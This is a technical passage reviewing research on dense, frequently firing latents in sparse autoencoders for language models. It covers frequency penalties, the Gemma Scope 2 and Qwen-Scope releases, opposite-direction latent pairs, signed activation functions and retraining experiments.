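A reader of the notes made the more basic objection that dense latents may together describe a part of the activation space that the language model uses on most tokens, in which case breaking them up would move the SAE further from the model's own features. The abstract of *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that these latents span much the same space across random seeds, which supports the premise. The reader also saw no principled reason to penalize spread, whereas the usual sparsity penalty at least relates to the length of the SAE's description of an activation.

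Counting bits strengthens this point, because the quadratic-frequency penalty favours dividing a latent's tokens among several latents even when this makes the description of the same signal longer. If one latent fires on 40% of tokens, an efficient code uses 0.97 bits per token on average to record whether it fires. Recording which latent fires, if any, takes 1.77 bits when four latents divide those tokens among them and each fires on 10% of all tokens.

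The team replied that the penalty might target the wrong thing. They defended ad hoc training methods, saying that they often work well in machine learning if the evaluation measures what researchers care about. The reader doubted that automated interpretability scores reliably measure that. This is a serious weakness, because those scores are the only evidence that removing dense latents helped. Smith and colleagues did not test the modified SAEs on practical tasks such as steering a model or detecting a concept. In the same notes, the team announced that it was giving SAE research a lower priority, and one member wrote that they would probably have checked the method further if that work had continued.

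### The best trade-off without dense latents

The experiment also bears on Rajamanoharan and colleagues' conjecture that gated SAEs are already close to the best trade-off available without dense latents.

The conjecture has some informal support. In the forum thread *jumprelu saes early access to gemma 2 saes*, a team member recalled that JumpReLU SAEs trained with L1 were not significantly better than gated ones, as the conjecture would predict if L1 had removed their dense latents.

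The 2025 result is evidence against the conjecture, because the quadratic-frequency SAEs had lost most of their dense latents and still compared favourably with gated SAEs on reconstruction at a given L0. At least on this layer of Gemma 2 9B, it seems possible to improve on gated SAEs even without dense latents.

The evidence is limited to one layer of one model, and the notes describe the comparison only in general terms. If the modified SAEs split the dense signals into smaller pieces instead of removing them, they would meet the conjecture's condition only nominally. Gated SAEs could then still be close to the best trade-off for a dictionary that leaves those signals out entirely.

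### What later releases chose

Google DeepMind used a version of this idea in Gemma Scope 2, its collection of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models. McDougall and colleagues combine two penalties. The main one is quadratic and pushes L0 toward a target, but it doesn't limit how often any one latent fires, so a second penalty targets high-frequency latents directly. The paper describes the second penalty in words but doesn't give its formula or weight.

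McDougall and colleagues measured firing frequencies over 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 51 million tokens. An aggressive version of the frequency penalty eliminated every latent with a firing frequency above 10%. Most of the remaining latents had low frequencies, with a long tail of higher ones. On Gemma 3 1B, more frequent latents were slightly less interpretable, but this trend was much weaker than in the 2025 notes. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because McDougall and colleagues only asked a language model to sort sequences into those that activate a latent and those that don't.

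Gemma Scope 2 shows that the frequency penalty works on a newer family of models, but McDougall and colleagues don't compare SAEs with and without it, so we can't tell what its drawbacks are. They also used Matryoshka training, in which the first part of the dictionary must reconstruct the input reasonably well without the rest. A small set of latents that has to describe every input will probably fire often, so the two methods may work against each other. Smith and colleagues had noted that they had not tried this combination.

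Other developers have not adopted this change. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the plain L0 penalty for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, with λ = 1 and a target L0 of 80 or 160. If the activations have an average squared length of 1, as in Gemma Scope, a plain L0 penalty with λ = 1 would add as much to the loss for each firing as the average error of an all-zero reconstruction. Training therefore probably used a penalty based on the distance from the target L0. Neither form would limit dense latents, and the paper reports no firing frequencies or counts of dead latents.

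The missing frequencies matter when the paper looks for latents involved in refusing harmful requests. It takes a short refusal of about 14 tokens and keeps the latents that fire on at least five of them. A latent that fires on 40% of all tokens would fire on five or six of these by chance. The paper then steers the model with the remaining latents, which should remove irrelevant ones, but their overall frequencies would have helped at the first step.

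*Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team's own collection, provides TopK SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. The team added an auxiliary loss with the same weight as AuxK and removed activations of extreme size from the training data. *Qwen-Scope* reports a negligible number of dead latents in almost all the SAEs, but its account of the training gives no figures for dense latents.

| Release | Activation function | Target L0 or $k$ | Penalty on frequent latents | Reported density |
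|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | JumpReLU | 10 to 150 | Yes | None above 10% with the aggressive version |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAEs | JumpReLU | 80 or 160 | No | No figures |
| Qwen-Scope | TopK | 50 or 100 | No | Few dead latents, no figures for dense ones |

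## Whether always-on latents are training errors

Google DeepMind penalized frequently active latents in Gemma Scope 2, while the Qwen team did not. Removing these dense latents loses nothing if they are by-products of training, but it makes the SAE describe the language model less well if they carry information that the model itself keeps on most tokens.

### The case for error

Rajamanoharan et al. and Smith et al. both found that dense latents are hard to explain. EleutherAI saw the same pattern when it scored explanations of more than 7,000 latents from two SAEs trained with different random seeds. Latents with low scores fired more often, whether or not the other SAE had learned a similar latent. Low scores are weaker evidence of training errors than they seem, because the scoring method needs a short description of the text on which a latent fires. A signal present on a third of all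 tokens may have no such description, even if the model relies on it.

Gao and colleagues suspected that a more specific fault produced the pairs of latents with nearly opposite decoder directions in their GPT-2 small SAEs. The less dense latent of each pair always looked uninterpretable, and they conjectured that it cancels spurious activations of the other. For example, suppose interference gives the first-token latent a value of 2 in the middle of a sentence, adding a vector of length 2 that doesn't belong in the reconstruction. A latent with the opposite decoder direction removes that vector if it also takes the value 2 on that token. The two activations have no net effect on the reconstruction, but they use up two of the $k$ latents allowed to be active on that token.

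Sun and colleagues mostly defend dense latents, but suspect that some are noisy aggregates of sparse features. Suppose 200 unrelated features each appear on 0.2% of tokens, and each has a small component along the same direction. A latent for that direction could fire whenever any of them is present, which would be on about 33% of tokens, even though none of the features is dense.

*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, reports that dense latents are unusually similar to the SAE's bias vector, which may be another sign of error. A bias that has not converged to the right value leaves the same error on every token, and a latent that fires often could correct it. However, the paper concludes that the dense latents' subspace is not an artifact.

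### Pairs that point in opposite directions

Sun and colleagues found opposite pairs among dense latents in general and interpret them as the two halves of one axis. They measure pairing with an antipodality score:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(\mathbf{w}_i, \mathbf{w}_j)\,\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the encoder direction of latent $i$ and $\mathbf{d}_i$ its decoder direction. If another latent's encoder and decoder directions each have a cosine similarity of −0.95 with those of latent $i$, the score is 0.90. Two nearly identical latents would also score high, but Sun and colleagues found scores near 1 only when both similarities were close to −1. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The trend held in JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and in TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 small.

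The encoder directions help to decide between the two readings. A latent can cancel another's spurious activations only if both fire on the same token. If two latents have opposite encoder directions, their pre-activations are $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b_1$ and $-\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b_2$, which sum to $b_1 + b_2$. Both can exceed a cutoff $t$ only if $b_1 + b_2$ is larger than $2t$, so with small biases at most one fires on any token. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that most dense latents have an opposite latent that never fires on the same token as they do.

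Cancellation can't explain pairs like these, but it could still explain some of OpenAI's pairs. Gao and colleagues reported only that those pairs had opposite decoder directions.

### Why one axis takes two latents

All five activation functions output only values of zero or more. A latent can therefore add its decoder direction to the reconstruction but never subtract it. Let $c$ be the input's position along a direction $\mathbf{u}$, measured from the SAE's bias, so that $c$ is positive on some tokens and negative on others. Two latents can reproduce it:

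$$c\,\mathbf{u} = \text{ReLU}(c)\,\mathbf{u} + \text{ReLU}(-c)\,(-\mathbf{u})$$

Strictly speaking, one latent could also do it. The decoder's bias would move to the low end of the axis, and the latent would supply the distance from there on every token. Sparsity pressure makes this a bad bargain. Suppose $c$ follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the single latent starts from −3:

| Arrangement | Frequency of each latent | Active latents per token | Average sum of values |
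|---|---|---|---|
| One latent, shifted by 3 | nearly 100% | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Opposite pair, no threshold | 50% | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Opposite pair, threshold 0.5 | 31% | 0.62 | 0.7 |

The pair with a threshold loses only 3% of the variance along the axis. It also has a smaller penalty under L0 or L1, and uses fewer active latents when $k$ is fixed. The table is also consistent with observed frequencies. Two latents that never fire together can't have an average firing frequency above 50%, which is also the top of the usual range for dense latents. The late-position and early-position latents of GPT-2 small look like two ends of one such axis, although Gao and colleagues don't describe them as opposites.

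### Activation functions that keep the sign

If non-negativity causes the pairing, an SAE with signed latents shouldn't need pairs. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, tested a rule that keeps the $k$ pre-activations of either sign that are furthest from zero. On sentences that differed only in the word "man" or "woman", one latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". Across four language models, their SAEs mostly had lower reconstruction error than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs at the same sparsity. But one signed latent can replace two non-negative ones, so SAEs of equal width don't have equal capacity. Zhu and colleagues also set the JumpReLU thresholds by hand to reach each sparsity level, which makes their JumpReLU baseline weak.

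*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) addressed the capacity problem by halving the number of latents. Each latent outputs a positive value when its gate's pre-activation is above one threshold, a negative value when it is below another, and zero in between. On artificial data made of signed axes, 128 of these latents matched the reconstruction quality of 256 ordinary gated latents to within 0.1%.

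They then compared SAEs with 16,384 signed latents to SAEs with 32,768 gated latents, at an L0 of 64, on three kinds of activation in each of two language models. Reconstruction was about equal, but the share of dead latents was 35 to 82 percentage points lower in the signed SAEs. Part of this difference is due to the smaller dictionary, but at equal width, signed latents still reduced the dead share by 26 to 57 points on MLP and attention outputs. On the residual stream, where Sun and colleagues studied dense latents, the dead share at equal width fell by 2 points in one model and rose by 10 in the other.

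If only a few dozen of the 16,384 latents form dense pairs, merging them frees very little of the dictionary, so the small effect on the residual stream isn't evidence against the signed-axis reading.

Signed latents would not remove density either. Merging a pair whose members fire on 30% and 25% of tokens gives one latent that fires on 55%, so the SAE would have fewer dense latents, but each would fire on more tokens. Both papers focus on reconstruction, dead latents and steering. A count of dense latents in signed and unsigned SAEs at the same L0 would be a useful addition.

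In a blinded audit of meaning, also by Wieciech and colleagues, a judge could rarely name an opposition between the two sides of a signed latent or between the members of a nearly opposite pair in a gated SAE. Two latents can apparently share an axis without representing opposite concepts, so an uninterpretable partner, like those Gao and colleagues saw, is poor evidence of failed optimization. The steering results fit the signed-axis reading less well, since one signed latent changed the model's behaviour in both directions while a pair of opposite non-negative latents did not. Wieciech and colleagues took those pairs from gated SAEs and did not select them for density.

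### The retraining test

Sun and colleagues tested directly whether dense latents come from the data or from the training procedure:

1. Train a TopK SAE on the residual stream at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, using a billion tokens.
2. Find the subspace that its dense latents span, and remove that subspace from every activation vector.
3. Train a new SAE on what is left.
4. For comparison, remove the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents from the original activations and train a third SAE.

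The experiment used SAE widths of 16,384 and 32,768 and measured firing frequencies on 100 million tokens. At both widths, the SAE trained without the dense latents' subspace had very few dense latents. Dense latents still appeared when the non-dense latents' subspace was removed instead.

Dense latents come in opposite pairs, so 100 of them span only about 50 dimensions, whereas 100 ordinary latents may span nearly 100. The control therefore probably removed more dimensions than removing the dense latents did, which makes it a stricter test than it seems, and dense latents still appeared. Sun and colleagues also found that the number of dense latents levelled off within about 100,000 training steps. This suggests that longer training does not remove them, though training may still have settled on a bad solution.

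If TopK training produced dense latents whatever the data, new ones should have formed in the directions left after the dense subspace was removed. They didn't, so something in the residual stream must lead to them. The test doesn't show what that is. Removing a direction shared by 200 rare features would give the same result as removing a true dense feature, because it would remove the component those features share. The dense subspace also probably carries far more variance than the control subspace, and a control matched for variance would show whether variance alone explains the result.

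The result also does not carry over to every activation function. Gated SAEs had fewer dense latents than TopK SAEs trained on the same Gemma 2 9B activations. So the directions come from the residual stream, but the activation function and its penalty influence whether the SAE represents them with a few dense latents or many rarer ones. The test could be repeated with gated SAEs. If removing the dense subspace also eliminated their extra latents with activation frequencies between 1% and 10%, that would suggest that gated SAEs split the same signals across more latents.

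Layer 25 is also the model's last layer, and the last two layers have more dense latents than the middle ones. In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues added a small linear component alongside BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at layer 12 of the same model. This component passes 24 signed numbers per token with no sparsity constraint, so it can carry dense signals that the SAE would otherwise have to reconstruct. The number of dense latents fell by up to 84%, and the remaining latents did better at sparse probing.

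The language model clearly uses the dense part of the residual stream, even if individual dense latents describe it badly. In the same experiment, removing the 24-dimensional component from the activations raised the model's next-token loss by a factor of 7.5. Removing the top 24 principal components, which span nearly the same space, raised it by a factor of 2.8. The gap is strangely large for such similar subspaces, but both increases are serious. The accuracy of a question-topic classifier fell from 98.7% to chance when Deng and colleagues removed the component, but hardly changed when they instead removed 2,048 sparse latents related to those topics.

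### What dense latents represent

To find out what individual dense latents do, Sun and colleagues examined Gemma Scope's SAEs with 16,384 latents on every layer of Gemma 2 2B. They sorted the dense latents into six classes by automatic tests:

| Class | Test | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text | 0.4 in either direction |
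| Context-binding | Share of steering-induced changes that go in the intended direction | 75% |
| Nullspace | Share of the encoder direction that lies where the output matrix has least effect | 20% |
| Alphabet | Share of the 100 most promoted or suppressed tokens with the same first character | 90% |
| Meaningful-word | How well the token's part of speech predicts firing (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.75 |
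| Principal-component | Cosine similarity with the first principal component | 0.75 |

Position latents are the easiest to accept as real, because a model always needs a rough estimate of its position in the sentence. Latents that track position within a sentence or paragraph appear mainly before layer 10, while those that track distance from the start of the text appear throughout the model. Adding artificial line breaks within a paragraph didn't disturb the paragraph latents, so they seem to follow real paragraph structure.

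Context-binding latents, found in the middle layers, stay active over long stretches of text, but on different subjects in different texts. In one text, one latent of a layer 12 pair fired on facts about a casino and its partner fired on the search for a buyer. In another, the first fired on healthcare and its partner on a press conference. Sun and colleagues had the model continue a text while they pushed its activations toward one latent of a pair. A second language model then judged which latent's earlier phrases the continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs that steered best, the judge was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when the phrases came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

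Sun and colleagues suggest that such a direction stores whatever the current topic is. Part of the gap is expected because any continuation tends to resemble the text it continues. They also can't rule out that the direction has a general but obscure meaning that stays the same across texts.

The unembedding matrix turns the final activation vector into a score for every possible next token. Some directions barely affect those scores but carry a substantial part of the vector's length, and nullspace latents read partly from these directions. At layer 25, only 0.4% of latents had more than a fifth of their encoder direction among the ten directions that affect the scores least. Three quarters of these latents were dense, accounting for 40% of the layer's dense latents.

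Removing one such pair made the model's predictions noticeably less uncertain. Freezing the normalization step that rescales the vector shrank this effect, so the model apparently uses this direction to adjust its confidence. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on uncertainty, and their role is unknown.

Alphabet latents, which raise or lower the scores of many possible next tokens that begin with the same letter, can be dense or sparse. Layer 25 has 114 of them, but only 21 are dense, and those 21 make up a fifth of the layer's dense latents. The latent for "R" fires on 16% of tokens, while one that promotes the narrower group starting with "br" fires on 0.6%.

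In the early layers, many dense latents fire on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Part of speech predicts when these latents fire with a score of about 0.8, measured on 10,000 sentences. These words make up much of ordinary text, so a latent that tracks them has to be dense.

The last class is small. An earlier workshop paper, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, reported that dense latents align with the main directions of variance. The later analysis found that one pair typically covers most of the first principal component, and that the other dense latents align only weakly with even the top five components. Changing the width or L0 did not remove the aligned pair or add many more aligned latents.

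Anthropic's April 2025 notes examine the ten densest units of a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the outputs of the model's MLP layers. The team had plausible explanations for six, mostly involving grammar and tokenization, such as commas, line breaks and content words. With 30 million units available, the team had expected dense units to split into rarer ones. Because these did not, the team saw a hint that all ten have some meaning.

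The transcoder's dense units did not form opposite pairs. Two had complementary roles, one for places where a sentence is unlikely to end and the other for places where it might, but their cosine similarity was only −0.14. Anthropic notes that there was no reason to expect pairs, because a transcoder's units describe computations, while an SAE's latents describe the contents of a vector.

### The unexplained majority

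Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents they studied, using cut-offs they chose by judgement. Their classification covers one JumpReLU SAE per layer of one model. The unexplained latents could be noise, or they could be real signals that the SAE represents along different directions from the model's. Dense latents are active together so often that many sets of directions would reconstruct the same subspace, and training does little to favour the set that the model uses.

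A latent that mixes $n$ independent signals equally has a correlation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ with each of them. The correlation is 0.71 for two signals, which easily passes the test for position latents, but 0.38 for seven, which fails even though every signal in the mixture is real.

Results from different random seeds fit this explanation. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that retraining changes the individual dense latents but not the subspace they span. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that, across SAE latents in general, those that don't reappear with a new seed still tend to lie in subspaces that do. It also uses an artificial example to show that training can recover the subspace spanned by a group of features without recovering the individual features. The unstable latents in that study were mostly rare ones that respond to surface details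 of the text, so it is better evidence for the general mechanism than for its role in dense latents.

### Features with more than one dimension

The forum objection to the quadratic-frequency penalty also rests on the possibility that some of the model's features have several dimensions. The latents that cover such features would fire often and look meaningless individually, and the penalty could break those features up.

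Suppose a model stores some quantity on every token as a point on a circle, and all positions are equally common. An SAE could cover the circle's plane with two pairs of opposite latents, or with twelve latents spaced 30 degrees apart, each firing only when the point is within 15 degrees of its direction. The last column uses the quadratic-frequency penalty with $\omega_0 = 0.1$.

| Arrangement | Frequency of each latent | Share of signal lost | L0 penalty | Quadratic-frequency penalty |
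|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposite pairs | 50% | none | 2λ | 12λ |
| Twelve latents | 8.3% | about 2% | λ | 1.8λ |

A plain L0 penalty already favours the twelve latents by λ per token, so it breaks up weak signals. The quadratic-frequency penalty favours them by about 10λ, so it would also break up signals with ten times as much variance. The histogram would then show no dense latents. Each of the twelve would fire in a narrow range of situations and might get a good interpretability score, but nothing in the dictionary would show that they belong together.

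Smith and colleagues accept that some dense latents may be pathological and others legitimate, and that a better loss would target only the pathological ones. Firing frequency alone can't distinguish the two, since a latent that mixes 200 rare features and a latent that represents one half of a real axis can each be active on a third of all tokens.
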